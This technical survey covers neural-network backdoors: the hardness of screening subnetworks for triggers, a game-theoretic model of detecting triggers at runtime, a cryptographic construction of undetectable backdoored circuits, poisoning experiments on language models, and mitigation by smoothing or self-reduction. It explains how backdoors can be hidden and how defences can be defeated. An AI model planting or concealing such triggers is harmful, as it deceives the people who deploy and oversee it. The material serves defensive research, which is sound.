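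Any subnetwork that gives the same output as the model on every possible input also does so on the trigger, so having several such explanations need not hide the trigger. It might still be hard to see in the subnetwork, as in Read's formula. The greater danger is checking an explanation on only some inputs. If the examiner never tries the input 11 on the XOR network, h3 alone passes every test, and the network appears to compute OR.

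The same thing happens with Read's formula for n = 20. The one-gate explanation "x20 AND x19" is right on all but one of the 1,048,576 inputs, but it leaves out the trigger. Methods that delete whatever makes no difference on the test inputs are likely to produce this sort of explanation, because a part that matters only on a trigger makes no difference unless the test inputs include that trigger. An examiner who uses these methods to look for triggers should therefore study the deleted parts as closely as the remaining ones.

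### The cost of finding an explanation

The other obstacle is that finding even one subnetwork with the desired property may take too long in a large network. An examiner with unlimited computing power could list all six working subsets of the XOR network, but would still have to choose between them. Adolfi and colleagues worked out how hard many versions of the search are in multi-layer perceptrons, which are plain networks of neurons arranged in layers and form part of every transformer.

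They distinguish local questions, about the network's behaviour on given inputs, from global ones, about its behaviour on all possible inputs. The table shows their main results, where "small" means no larger than a limit the examiner sets.

| Question | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|
| Does some small subnetwork give the model's output by itself? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Does deleting some small set of neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
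| Does fixing some small set of neurons at a given value change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Does copying in some small set of activations from another input carry over that input's output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Does some small set of neurons overlap with every subnetwork that is enough by itself? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Does the output survive the deletion of any few neurons from a chosen set? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
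| How many small subnetworks are enough by themselves? | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Which neurons respond to every input in one list and to none in another? | Polynomial time | Open |

The class #P contains counting problems, in which the task is to count the certificates of an NP problem, such as the satisfying assignments of a formula. Counting them is at least as hard as deciding whether any exist.

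The top row shows why global questions, such as screening for triggers, can be harder. To check a proposed subnetwork on one input, the examiner runs it and compares its output with the model's. This is easy, so the local problem is in NP, although finding the subnetwork is hard even for that one input. To check the subnetwork on all inputs, the examiner has to decide whether two networks are equivalent, so the global question falls in the same class as formula minimisation.

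Adolfi and colleagues also asked whether these problems become easier when some quantity, such as the size of the subnetwork, is small. Searching for a subnetwork of five neurons among 1,000 by trying every combination means checking about 8 trillion of them, which takes a little over two hours at a billion per second. For ten neurons it takes about 8 million years. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, no method has a running time that grows only modestly with the size of the model, even if it is allowed to grow steeply with the size of the subnetwork. This remains true if the model also has few layers, few inputs and outputs, and small weights, so keeping models shallow would not solve the problem.

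Approximation does not help much either. Adolfi and colleagues rule out efficient methods that always come within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest sufficient subnetwork, and efficient schemes that can get as close to its size, in percentage terms, as the examiner likes. They also rule out three kinds of probabilistic method, including those that may fail on a small number of cases. Searching for inputs instead of neurons is no easier, because finding a small set of input values that fixes the model's output whatever the other inputs are is NP-hard even for a network with one hidden layer.

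### What can be found efficiently

An examiner can answer some weaker questions efficiently. Adolfi and colleagues define a quasi-minimal subnetwork as one that gives the right output on a given input and contains at least one neuron, identified by the method, whose deletion changes that output. Many of its other neurons may be superfluous. One way to find such a subnetwork is to delete the model's neurons in a fixed order until the output changes. The network just before the change is quasi-minimal, and the method identifies the neuron whose deletion caused the change. If deleting every neuron changes the output, the examiner can find a point where the output changes by repeated halving, which takes about 20 runs for a million neurons.

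Adolfi and colleagues use this to explain the mixed record of existing methods. One automated method from 2023 deletes components one at a time whenever the effect on the output is small. It runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the hard problems in general, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal subnetworks. These often look like good explanations but may contain unnecessary parts and fail on untested inputs. The deletion orders that left h4 in the XOR network are a small example. Researchers don't yet know whether there is an efficient way to find a subnetwork of any size with no unnecessary parts, even for a single input.

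Finding neurons that respond to one list of inputs but not another is also easy, since it only requires running the model on both lists and comparing activations. But to find a trigger's neurons this way, an examiner would need examples of the trigger for the first list. A quasi-minimal subnetwork for an ordinary input may also contain none of the trigger's mechanism. Both methods are therefore more useful for studying a known trigger than for finding one.

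These are also worst-case results, so some methods could still work on most real networks, including satisfiability solvers for the NP-complete questions. Trained networks might also have helpful structure that the networks in the hardness proofs lack. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the experiments so far count against it, because existing methods often give incomplete or inconsistent explanations. Those failures could also mean that the methods are poor. To tell these possibilities apart, someone would have to identify the structure of trained networks and show whether a method could exploit it.

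## When a trigger can be detected as it is used

Even if static screening fails, whoever runs the model has another chance to detect a backdoor, because an attacker must supply the trigger to activate it. A defender who can reliably recognise triggers as they arrive can keep a backdoored model in service and refuse the suspicious inputs.

Christiano and colleagues modeled runtime detection as a game and worked out who wins for several classes of function. A defender can win for decision trees with a check that takes no longer than running the tree once. No efficient check works for circuits in general if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) exist.

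### The moves of the game

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution D of inputs and a clean function f from an agreed class.
2. Chance picks a trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker sees x* and chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on x* and disagree with f on at most a share ε of inputs from D.
4. A fair coin decides what the defender receives: either f with a fresh random input from D, or f* with x*.
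5. The defender accepts or rejects. Accepting is right in the first case and rejecting in the second.

The defender sees the full description of the function, knows ε, and can draw further inputs from D and run the function on them. If the attacker can't find an f* that meets the conditions, the defender wins that case automatically. A class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if a single method wins with at least that probability against every attacker, including those with unlimited computing power. A confidence of 50% is worthless because guessing achieves it.

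All the functions output a single bit. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* suggests applying the game to a larger model by reading its output one bit at a time. It is a less technical account of the work, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where the four authors did the research.

### Why the trigger must be random

If attackers could choose the trigger, they could take two functions that agree on almost every input and use an input where the functions differ as the trigger. Either function could equally well be the clean one, so in general the defender could do no better than guess.

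A random trigger does not help the defender if the attacker sees it before choosing f. Christiano and colleagues show this with point functions, which output 1 on a single input only. Suppose the inputs have 128 bits and D is uniform. After seeing x*, the attacker chooses a clean function that outputs 1 only on x* and a backdoored function that outputs 1 only on some other random input. In effect, the attacker has called a function with a trigger clean and then removed the trigger. The two functions disagree on only two of the 2^128 inputs. Whichever way the coin falls, the defender receives a function that outputs 1 on one random input, together with an unrelated random input, so the two cases look exactly alike.

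In the actual game, the attacker has to commit to f first. Say f outputs 1 only on the input a. The random trigger is almost certainly not a, so f outputs 0 on it and f* has to output 1. The defender can therefore reject whenever the function outputs 1, and will almost never be wrong.

### A defender with unlimited time

How well a defender without time limits can do depends almost entirely on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling those inputs with 0s and 1s, some function in the class produces those labels. The VC dimension d is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

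Point functions have VC dimension 1, because none of them outputs 1 on two different inputs. The XORs of subsets of n input bits have VC dimension n. They shatter the n inputs that contain a single 1, since each of these inputs gets the label 1 exactly when the bit that equals 1 is in the subset. Shattering d inputs requires at least 2^d different functions, so if every function in a class has a description of B bits, the VC dimension is at most B. For neural networks, ARC says the VC dimension is close to the number of parameters.

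Christiano and colleagues prove that the highest confidence a defender can guarantee is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ(dε) means dε up to a constant factor. Their proof gives both sides of the bound explicitly. Some method wins with probability at least 1 − 15dε, and no method can guarantee more than 1 − (d − 1)ε/2, unless these fall below 1/2. Rare triggers, which are the hardest to find by testing, are therefore the easiest to detect in use.

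The defender's method adapts a voting argument that Hanneke, Karbasi and colleagues devised for corrupted training data in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (2022). To estimate what the clean function would have output on the given input, the defender draws random inputs, labels them by running the given function, and trains a learning algorithm on them. The algorithm then predicts the output on the given input. Even a backdoored function labels almost all random inputs correctly, so the algorithm learns something close to the clean function. If its prediction differs from the function's actual output, the input is probably a trigger.

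Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth showed in 1994 that a batch of m − 1 labelled inputs is enough to predict the output on another random input with an error rate of at most d/m. A larger batch would improve the prediction, but it would also be more likely to include an input that f* labels wrongly. The defender therefore takes m just above 1/(5ε), which keeps the chance of a wrong label in the batch to at most one in five. To make up for the bad batches, the defender repeats the procedure many times with new samples and takes a majority vote.

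Suppose d = 1,000 and ε = 10^−7. Each vote then uses 2 million samples and is wrong on a random input with probability at most 0.05%. If the defender received the clean function, the majority is wrong with probability at most 0.1%. If the defender received the backdoored one, at least half the votes can be wrong only if a quarter of them had bad batches or a quarter were wrong despite good batches. With 2,000 votes, the probability of the first is below one in 20,000, and that of the second is at most 0.2%. More votes can't reduce the 0.2%, because every vote concerns the same input, which may be one that the learning algorithm keeps getting wrong. Averaged over the coin, the defender wins about 99.8% of the time.

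The table shows both sides of the bound for d = 1,000.

| ε | Samples per vote | Some method wins at least | No method can guarantee more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−9 | 200,000,000 | 99.9985% | 99.99995% |
| 10^−7 | 2,000,000 | 99.85% | 99.995% |
| 10^−5 | 20,000 | 85% | 99.5% |
| 10^−4 | 2,000 | 50% | 95% |
| 10^−3 | 200 | 50% | 50.05% |

At ε = 10^−4, the guarantee is no better than guessing, although a better method might exist. At ε = 10^−3, no method could help much.

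The limit in the last column comes from an attacker who uses a shattered set of 1,000 inputs. The distribution gives 999 of them probability ε each and gives the last input the remaining probability. The attacker labels the 999 inputs at random to get f and, if the trigger is one of them, flips its label to get f*. The class contains both functions because it shatters the set. A random labelling with one label flipped is still a random labelling, so the defender can only guess. With ε = 10^−4, the trigger falls among the 999 inputs about 10% of the time, and the defender loses half of those games.

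Detection would be less reliable in use than a win rate of 99.8% suggests, because half of the inputs in the game are triggers. The proof allows false alarms on up to 0.1% of ordinary inputs, or 1,000 in every million. At that rate, if only one input in a million were a trigger, nearly every alarm would be false.

The method also scales badly. For a network with a billion parameters and a VC dimension of about a billion, a guarantee of 98.5% requires ε = 10^−12. Each vote would then take 200 billion samples and a new round of training. ARC replies that VC bounds are notoriously pessimistic for neural networks, and that a learning-based defence improves whenever learning works better than the theory predicts.

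Christiano and colleagues give a second method, which draws one function at random from the class, favouring those close to the given function, and checks whether the two agree on the given input. This avoids relearning the function from scratch. The method multiplies each candidate's starting weight by e^(−mq), where q is the share of inputs on which the candidate disagrees with the given function and m sets how strongly the method favours close functions.

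The clean function f and the backdoored function f* disagree so rarely that their neighbourhoods are almost the same. The probability of drawing any particular candidate differs between the two neighbourhoods by a factor of at most e^(2mε), or about 7.4 for m = 1/ε. So if candidates drawn near f are seldom wrong about f's output on the trigger, candidates drawn near f* are at most about 7.4 times as likely to be wrong about it. The resulting guarantee is only a logarithmic factor weaker than the one for voting. Christiano and colleagues hope that small random changes to a network's weights could replace the random draw, because making them would take much less computation than repeated training, but they have no proof that this works.

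### Learning makes defence possible

The learning algorithm of Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues call a class efficiently defendable if some method wins with probability 1 − δ in time polynomial in n and 1/δ, provided that ε is smaller than 1/p(n, 1/δ) for some fixed polynomial p. The bound on ε is needed because even a defender with unlimited computing power loses when ε is too large.

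The voting method is faster when it uses a faster learning algorithm. A class is efficiently PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable if an efficient algorithm can take random labelled inputs from any distribution and, with high probability, produce a function that is right on nearly all inputs from that distribution. The voting method can use this algorithm to relearn the function, so every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable. In the proof, the defender relearns the function 922 times for 99% confidence, each time with an error rate of at most one in 1,200.

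This method only runs the given function, so obfuscating the function can't stop it. If the defender can learn the clean function accurately enough, they can detect a random trigger when it is used, however well the attacker has hidden the mechanism.

The converse does not hold, since some classes are easy to defend but impossible to learn efficiently. A class can be easy to defend because its functions differ too much to allow a rare trigger. For example, any two different XORs of input bits disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so if D is uniform, the attacker has no valid f* to choose. The XOR functions are also easy to learn, but Christiano and colleagues found a class that rules out rare triggers and isn't, made up of 2^n random functions of n bits. For n = 20, two such functions typically disagree on about 524,288 of the 1,048,576 inputs, give or take several hundred, so the defender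 can win by accepting everything. No efficient algorithm can learn the class, because the outputs on some inputs don't help it predict the others.

The efficient version of this result assumes that every program can query a shared random function. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that a pseudorandom function would work instead if one-way functions exist.

The class can also be extended so that the attacker always has a valid move. Each function in the new class is a random function with one exceptional input, which is written openly in the function's description. The attacker can now insert a trigger, but the defender only has to check whether the given input is the exceptional one.

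### Decision trees

A more natural example is the decision tree, which tests one input bit at a time and goes left or right depending on its value until it reaches a leaf marked 0 or 1. Christiano and colleagues measure a tree's size by its number of leaves. Their defence runs the tree once on the given input and rejects the input if the leaf's depth, the number of different bits tested to reach it, is too large.

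Suppose the tree has 1,000 leaves and D is uniform. A leaf at depth k receives a fraction 2^−k of all inputs, so the leaves at depth 30 or more together receive at most 1,000 × 2^−30 of them, less than one in a million. A random input to a clean tree will therefore almost never reach such a leaf, and rejecting all inputs that do causes very few false alarms.

A trigger, however, has to reach a deep leaf. Let a be the depth of the leaf it reaches in the clean tree, and b the depth of the leaf it reaches in the backdoored tree. Together, the trees test at most a + b bits of the trigger. Any input that matches the trigger on those bits reaches the same two leaves, so the trees disagree on it too. They therefore disagree on at least a share 2^−(a+b) of inputs. If ε is 2^−60, then a + b must be at least 60. Because the trigger is random, a is below 30 except with probability less than one in a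 million. When a is below 30, b is at least 31, so the defender rejects the input.

Accepting more false alarms makes it possible to detect triggers that are less rare. Rejecting at depth 20 raises the limit on false alarms to about one in a thousand, but it works for any ε up to 2^−40, about one in a trillion.

Rearranging the tree doesn't help the attacker, because the argument applies to every tree of that size that computes f*. To change the output on a single 128-bit input, for instance, the attacker may need a path that tests all 128 bits, since any shorter path would lead other inputs to the same leaf. Read's formula shows that a Boolean formula can make a rare case look like a common one, which a tree cannot do.

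The defence depends on the distribution. If D favoured inputs that followed one long path through the clean tree, ordinary inputs would routinely reach a deep leaf. Christiano and colleagues prove their theorem only for the uniform distribution, though they suspect that similar checks would work for other functions that are constant on large regions, perhaps even with other distributions.

Relearning the tree would also work as a defense. An efficient algorithm exists for learning small decision trees when the learner can choose its own inputs, and a defender who has the tree can run the tree on any input. Nobody seems to know whether small trees can be learned efficiently from random examples alone, even under the uniform distribution. The depth check is much faster than relearning because it needs no inputs other than the one being checked.

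### Why circuits in general cannot be defended

Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient method for polynomial-size circuits wins the game noticeably more often than guessing, assuming that one-way functions and iO exist. This goes further than the earlier results about static screening, because the defender is given the trigger and still can't recognise it.

A hidden password check would not be enough to prove this. Suppose the clean function always outputs 0 and the backdoored one outputs 1 on the trigger. However well the attacker hides the check, the defender can try a few thousand random inputs, see that they all give 0, and conclude that an output of 1 is suspicious. The attacker needs a clean function whose output on the trigger the defender cannot predict.

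A pseudorandom function provides this. It takes a secret key K and an input x, and outputs a bit F_K(x). Anyone with the key can compute it, but no efficient test based only on chosen inputs and their outputs can distinguish it from a table of random bits. The proof also requires the function to be puncturable. For any input x*, the holder of K can produce a punctured key that gives the right output on every other input, while F_K(x*) still looks random to anyone who has only the punctured key.

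A standard way to do this starts with a random string as the key and applies a pseudorandom generator that doubles the string's length. The left half belongs to inputs that start with 0 and the right half to inputs that start with 1. Applying the generator again to each half gives a string for every two-bit beginning, and so on until every input has its own string. For three-bit inputs, a key punctured at 101 contains the strings for the beginnings 0, 11 and 100. These are enough to compute the strings for the other seven inputs, but not the one for 101. With 128-bit inputs, a punctured key contains only 128 strings.

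In the proof, the clean circuit is an obfuscated circuit for F_K with a random key, and D is uniform. The backdoored circuit is an obfuscated circuit that computes F_K with the punctured key on every input except x*, where it outputs the opposite of F_K(x*). Christiano and colleagues then build a chain of pairs from what the defender sees in the clean case to what the defender sees in the backdoored case, and show that no efficient test can distinguish any pair from the next.

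| Circuit and input | Change from the row above | Why no efficient test can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Clean circuit, random input | | |
| Clean circuit, x* | The input is now the trigger | The trigger is also random, and the clean circuit doesn't depend on it |
| Intermediate circuit, x* | The circuit now uses the punctured key and a stored copy of the correct output for x* | It still computes the same function, so iO hides the change |
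| Backdoored circuit, x* | The stored output is now the wrong one | The punctured key reveals nothing useful about which output is correct |

The first change makes no difference, because the two pairs have exactly the same distribution. To hide the second, the attacker must pad the circuits to the same size. A test that detected the third could be used to guess F_K(x*) from the punctured key more often than chance allows, which the definition of a puncturable function rules out. Since each change alters the result of any efficient test by at most a negligible amount, so do all three together. The defender therefore can't distinguish the first pair from the last, as the game requires.

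The construction above needs obfuscation because the strings in a punctured key cover every input but one. Without obfuscation, the defender could read the missing input from the key and compare it with the given one. ARC suggests that iO may be stronger than necessary, and that a private puncturable function, whose punctured keys hide the missing input, might be enough.

A defender with unlimited computing power would win this same game easily. If the circuits have descriptions of at most a million bits, their VC dimension is at most a million. With 128-bit inputs and ε = 2^−128, the voting method would then fail with probability below 10^−31. The circuit and the input together contain enough information to recognise the trigger, but no efficient method can extract that information.

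The result also depends on how the functions are written down. The backdoored function is a pseudorandom function with one exceptional input, so it is very similar to a random function with a stated exception. The latter is easy to defend because its description has to include the exception, which a defender can quickly check, while a general circuit can conceal it.

### What the theorems take for granted

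Choosing the trigger at random helps the defender, which makes the impossibility result stronger and the positive results weaker. An attacker who could choose the trigger would find circuits at least as easy to attack. But the guarantee for voting relies on the learning algorithm being right about most random inputs, and an attacker might choose one that it gets wrong. The depth check for trees has the same weakness, since an attacker could pick a trigger that already reached a deep leaf in the clean tree. ARC proposes studying other restrictions, such as letting the attacker choose any trigger that passes a test requiring a lot of computation.

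ARC also proposes limiting the attacker's computing power. A polynomial limit would not help the defender of general circuits, because the attacker in the proof already runs in polynomial time. The limit would have to be tight enough to prevent obfuscation.

It matters more that the defender doesn't know the model's history. In the proof for circuits, anyone with the original key K could detect the trigger immediately by computing F_K on the given input and comparing the result with the circuit's output.

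The proof also relies on a clean function that nobody without the key can predict. One such function is enough to show that the class of all circuits isn't defendable, but the functions people want from a model are usually more predictable. Two networks trained separately to recognise handwritten digits agree on most images, so one can serve as a rough check on the other. But they also disagree on some ordinary images, and each disagreement looks like a trigger.

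Finally, the attacker in the game can choose any function in the class, whereas many real attackers can only tamper with training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that this limit removes the obstacle posed by obfuscation. Kaneko considers attackers who influence a model only through the labels of its training examples, which show whether each input satisfies a secret rule. If training on those examples teaches the model the rule, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. An attacker can't use this method to plant a rule that nobody can learn efficiently from examples.

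Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. The first rule checked whether the number at a secret position was at least 512. After training on 10,000 triggers along with other examples, the attacked models followed this rule on new lists with 86% to 94% accuracy. Defenders who trained the same models on the same number of labelled examples recovered the rule with 85% to 93% accuracy. The second rule multiplied the 16 numbers by secret weights, added the results and checked whether the remainder after division by 1,024 was at least 512. On this rule, both the attacked models and the defenders' models stayed at about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, although the attacked models had memorised most of their training examples.

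Kaneko's defender starts with labelled examples of the trigger, whereas the defender in Christiano and colleagues' game has none. If the rule accepts only one input, any set of examples that includes that input already reveals the trigger. Kaneko accepts that obtaining representative examples is a separate problem, and tested one way around it for rules that require several particular strings to appear in a text. Kaneko used an existing search tool to find likely triggers in the backdoored model, and used the model's own responses as labels. With one or two strings, these labels worked as well as the true ones. With three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples, and with ten, most attempts did not succeed within the limit of 10,000 examples. The theorem also does not cover attackers who edit the weights directly, control the randomness used in training, or tailor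 the training inputs to a secret key.

### Circuits of logarithmic depth

Christiano and colleagues ask whether polynomial-size circuits are efficiently defendable if their depth grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs, and the answer is unknown. This class lies between decision trees and general circuits, and its circuits compute the same functions as polynomial-size Boolean formulas.

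Neither main argument settles the question. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can learn such circuits, so relearning can't serve as a defence for the whole class. The impossibility proof doesn't apply directly either, because both players' functions have to belong to the class, and the proof doesn't ensure that the obfuscated circuits are shallow enough. A defence might instead inspect the circuit's structure, as the depth check does for trees. Read's formula defeats only the simplest version of this approach.

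London and Kanade give constant-depth circuits for transformers with constant precision and a fixed number of layers. Replacing each many-input gate with a tree of two-input gates turns these into circuits of logarithmic depth. An efficient defence for logarithmic-depth circuits would therefore also cover a single pass through such a transformer, at least for triggers that are random and rare enough. It would not automatically cover a model that writes a long text, because each new word depends on the words before it, which makes the whole computation much deeper than a single pass.

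## Removing a trigger's effect without finding it

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved under cryptographic assumptions that static screening can fail for some restricted kinds of network, even with white-box access. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) considers feedforward networks that take discrete inputs, compress them with a fixed random first layer and roughly preserve distances after that. It claims that even unlimited computing power would barely help an inspector find backdoors in these networks that make very different inputs give nearly equal outputs.

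A defender who can't find a trigger may still be able to stop it from working. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show that a little extra training doesn't remove every backdoor. The defences that come with guarantees instead run the model on randomly chosen inputs and combine the outputs.

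### Averaging over nearby inputs

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues imagine a tax office that buys a model to pick out suspicious tax returns. The supplier has secretly arranged that a tiny change to any return, such as writing "St." for "Street", gets it approved. Smoothing is a defence against triggers of this kind. The defender adds random noise to the input many times, runs the model on each noisy copy and averages the outputs:

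h̃(x) = average of h(x + t)

Here h is the supplied model, and each coordinate of the noise t has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If an attacker changes x to x′ by much less than σ, the noisy copies of x and x′ cover almost the same region, so their averages are almost equal. For outputs between −1 and 1, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that

|h̃(x) − h̃(x′)| ≤ (e√2/σ) × ‖x − x′‖

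where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two inputs. This holds for every model, however its builder designed it.

Averaging also blurs correct answers, so it works only if the correct function is smooth. Suppose the correct output changes by at most L per unit of distance and the inputs are uniform on some region. Averaging over noise of size σ in each of the d input coordinates then adds at most 2Lσ√d to the model's average error. The √d appears because this noise moves the input by about σ√d in total.

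This condition is hard to meet. For an image with 160,000 pixel values, √d is 400. To stop a trigger's change from moving the smoothed output by more than 1/4, the defender must set σ to about 15 times the length of that change, so the noise moves the input about 6,000 times as far as the trigger does. The theorem then guarantees an added error below 0.1 only if the correct output changes by at most 0.000008 over the length of the trigger's change.

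These are worst-case bounds, and smoothing can do better on real images. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) used smoothing to build a classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and certified that it was right on 49% of images after any change of length below 0.5. But that limit is small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing one colour value of one pixel by half its range is a change of length 0.5.

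The bound on h̃ holds whatever the correct function is, so a defender can smooth any model and then test on labelled examples whether it is still accurate enough. Smoothing makes the model slower to use, because estimating h̃(x) to within 0.01 with 99% confidence takes about 106,000 runs. Estimating it to within 0.1 takes about 1,060.

An attacker who knows σ can defeat smoothing by using a larger change. Smoothing also gives nearby inputs similar outputs but doesn't ensure that those outputs are right. A supplier who wants the tax office to approve one person's return can therefore corrupt the model's output on every return close to it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues point out that this defeats smoothing without noticeably lowering the model's overall accuracy, since those returns may be a tiny share of all inputs.

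### Recovering an answer from random inputs

Random self-reduction uses inputs that may be nowhere near the given one. It works when a known equation relates the correct output on one input to the correct outputs on others. Let f be the XOR of some subset of the input bits, and write + for XOR, applied bit by bit. Then for any x and r,

f(x) = f(x + r) + f(r)

because each bit of r in the subset appears twice and cancels. The defender picks r at random, runs the model on x + r and on r, and adds the two outputs.

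For example, let f(x) = x1 + x3, and suppose the model is right except on the trigger 110, where it outputs 0 instead of 1. The table shows the result for every choice of r when x is the trigger.

| r | x + r | Output on r | Output on x + r | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 110 | 0 | 0 | 0 (wrong) |
| 001 | 111 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 010 | 100 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 011 | 101 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 010 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
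| 101 | 011 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 110 | 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 (wrong) |
| 111 | 001 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Six of the eight choices give the right answer, although the model itself is always wrong on this input.

If a larger model is wrong on 1% of all inputs, each run is wrong with probability 1%, because r is uniformly random and so x + r is too, whatever x is. The sum is then wrong with probability at most 2%. The defender can reduce this probability by repeating the procedure with new values of r and taking a majority vote.

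| Repetitions | Runs of the model | Chance of a wrong answer, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2% |
| 3 | 6 | 0.12% |
| 5 | 10 | 0.0078% |
| 11 | 22 | 2.8 × 10^−8 |
| 21 | 42 | 6.1 × 10^−14 |

These figures hold even if an attacker chose both x and the 1% of inputs on which the model is wrong. The attacker here can choose the trigger but not the correct function, whereas in Christiano and colleagues' game the attacker chose the clean function and the trigger was random.

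According to *Learning Randomized Reductions* (2024), Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali defined this idea, random self-reducibility, in 1984 to show that some encryption is hard to break on average if the underlying problem is hard in the worst case. Later researchers used it to correct faulty programs.

Correcting accidental faults is easier than defending against an attacker, as an example from Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues illustrates. A program that adds and subtracts modulo n is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random u and has the program compute x + u and y − u, then add the results. The chance that any of the three steps goes wrong is at most 45%, so a majority vote over many choices of u gives the right answer. But the last step always adds two numbers whose sum is x + y. An attacker who corrupted the program only on pairs with that sum (one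 pair in n) would spoil every repetition. To defend against an attacker, each input on which the defender runs the model must be random on its own, as r and x + r are for a random r.

### Local and global mitigation

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call a procedure like the XOR vote a local mitigator, because it returns a clean answer for one input. A global mitigator returns a whole clean model. In either case, the result has to be nearly the same for every sufficiently accurate model the supplier might provide, backdoored or not. The procedure must also take less work than training a new model, since a defender who could train one would not need the supplier's. All their methods need only black-box access, so obfuscating the model doesn't stop them.

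The defender can check the supplied model's accuracy on a modest number of labelled examples, but usually has to assume that the correct function is close to some function in a suitable family. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues give local mitigators for linear functions and polynomials of real numbers, and a global mitigator for "Fourier-heavy" functions of bits. The inputs must be drawn uniformly from a known region, and for the local mitigators that region must also be bounded and convex.

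For real numbers, the equation f(x) = f(x − r) + f(r) is no longer enough, because x − r may lie outside the permitted region or in a part of it that the attacker has corrupted. The local mitigator for linear functions instead picks two points on a line through x, each uniformly random on its own. It extrapolates from the model's outputs at these points to estimate the function's value at x, repeats this with new points, and takes the median of the estimates.

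Extrapolation magnifies small errors. In many dimensions, most of a region's volume lies near its edge, so the two points tend to be close together and far from x. Suppose they are 0.98 and 0.99 units from x, and the model's outputs there are off by 0.001 in opposite directions. The value extrapolated to x is then off by 0.197, almost 200 times as much.

| Correct function is close to | Mitigator | How much the error may grow |
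|---|---|---|
| A linear function of n real numbers | Local | 20n times |
| The same, if noise in the correct labels is harmless | Local | In proportion to n^0.9 |
| A polynomial of degree d in n real numbers | Local | (cnd²)^d times, for some constant c |
| A Fourier-heavy function of bits | Global | Slightly more than 4 times |

For a linear function of 1,000 numbers, the first row requires the model to be accurate to within 0.000005 on most inputs to guarantee answers within 0.1. The method in the second row also uses labelled examples to estimate and remove any bias the attacker introduced. For a polynomial of degree 3 in 100 numbers, the growth is 729 million times c³. In return, the defender needs much less data. The basic linear mitigator and the polynomial one use no labelled examples, and the number of runs does not depend on n, whereas relearning a linear function takes a number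 of examples at least proportional to n.

The global mitigator relies on the fact that every function of bits is a weighted sum of XORs. If we write each bit as 1 or −1, XOR becomes multiplication, and the majority of x, y and z is

(x + y + z − xyz)/2.

A function is Fourier-heavy if all its nonzero weights are far from zero, as they are here, where every weight is 1/2 or −1/2. The Goldreich–Levin algorithm can find the terms with large weights by running the supplied model on chosen inputs. A rare trigger can't change this list of terms, because changing the output on a share ε of inputs shifts each weight by at most 2ε. The defender keeps only the list, which any sufficiently accurate model would have produced, and estimates the weights of these terms afresh from labelled examples.

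The theorem covers decision trees whose depth is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of input bits. For 128 bits and depth 7, it requires the supplied model to be wrong on at most about 1.7 inputs in a million, and the clean model that the mitigator produces may be wrong on about seven in a million. The mitigator runs in polynomial time, while researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn all the functions these trees can represent from random examples alone.

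For some functions, however, mitigation can't be more efficient than relearning. Random functions are again an example, because a random function's outputs on other inputs don't help predict its output on x.

A defence that acts after seeing the input may also be stronger than any fixed model. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025, *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*) prove this for certain generative tasks under cryptographic assumptions, although they consider adversarial inputs in general rather than planted triggers.

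### Language models

Language models do not meet most of these conditions. Changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, so the correct answer does not vary smoothly with the text. A trigger may also be a topic or style that survives random edits, in which case most nearby texts contain the trigger too.

Random self-reduction requires an equation relating the correct answers for different inputs, and no such equation is known for a task like summarising a letter. *Learning Randomized Reductions* presents a tool that searches for these equations by running a program on random values, fitting candidates and formally verifying them, but in most language tasks there is nothing exact to verify. The defender would also need random texts that were each typical of the model's normal inputs and related to the given text in a known way.

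Free text makes voting difficult as well, because two good answers rarely match word for word. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) reviews smoothing methods against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safety training. Most of the methods for generated text need a second language model to judge the answers or paraphrase the prompts, and the defender may have to protect that model too.

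Some recent defences for language models remove a backdoor only after finding its trigger. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) first detects inputs that contain the trigger, and *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) changes the model's weights once the defender knows the trigger. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) aims to remove unknown triggers.

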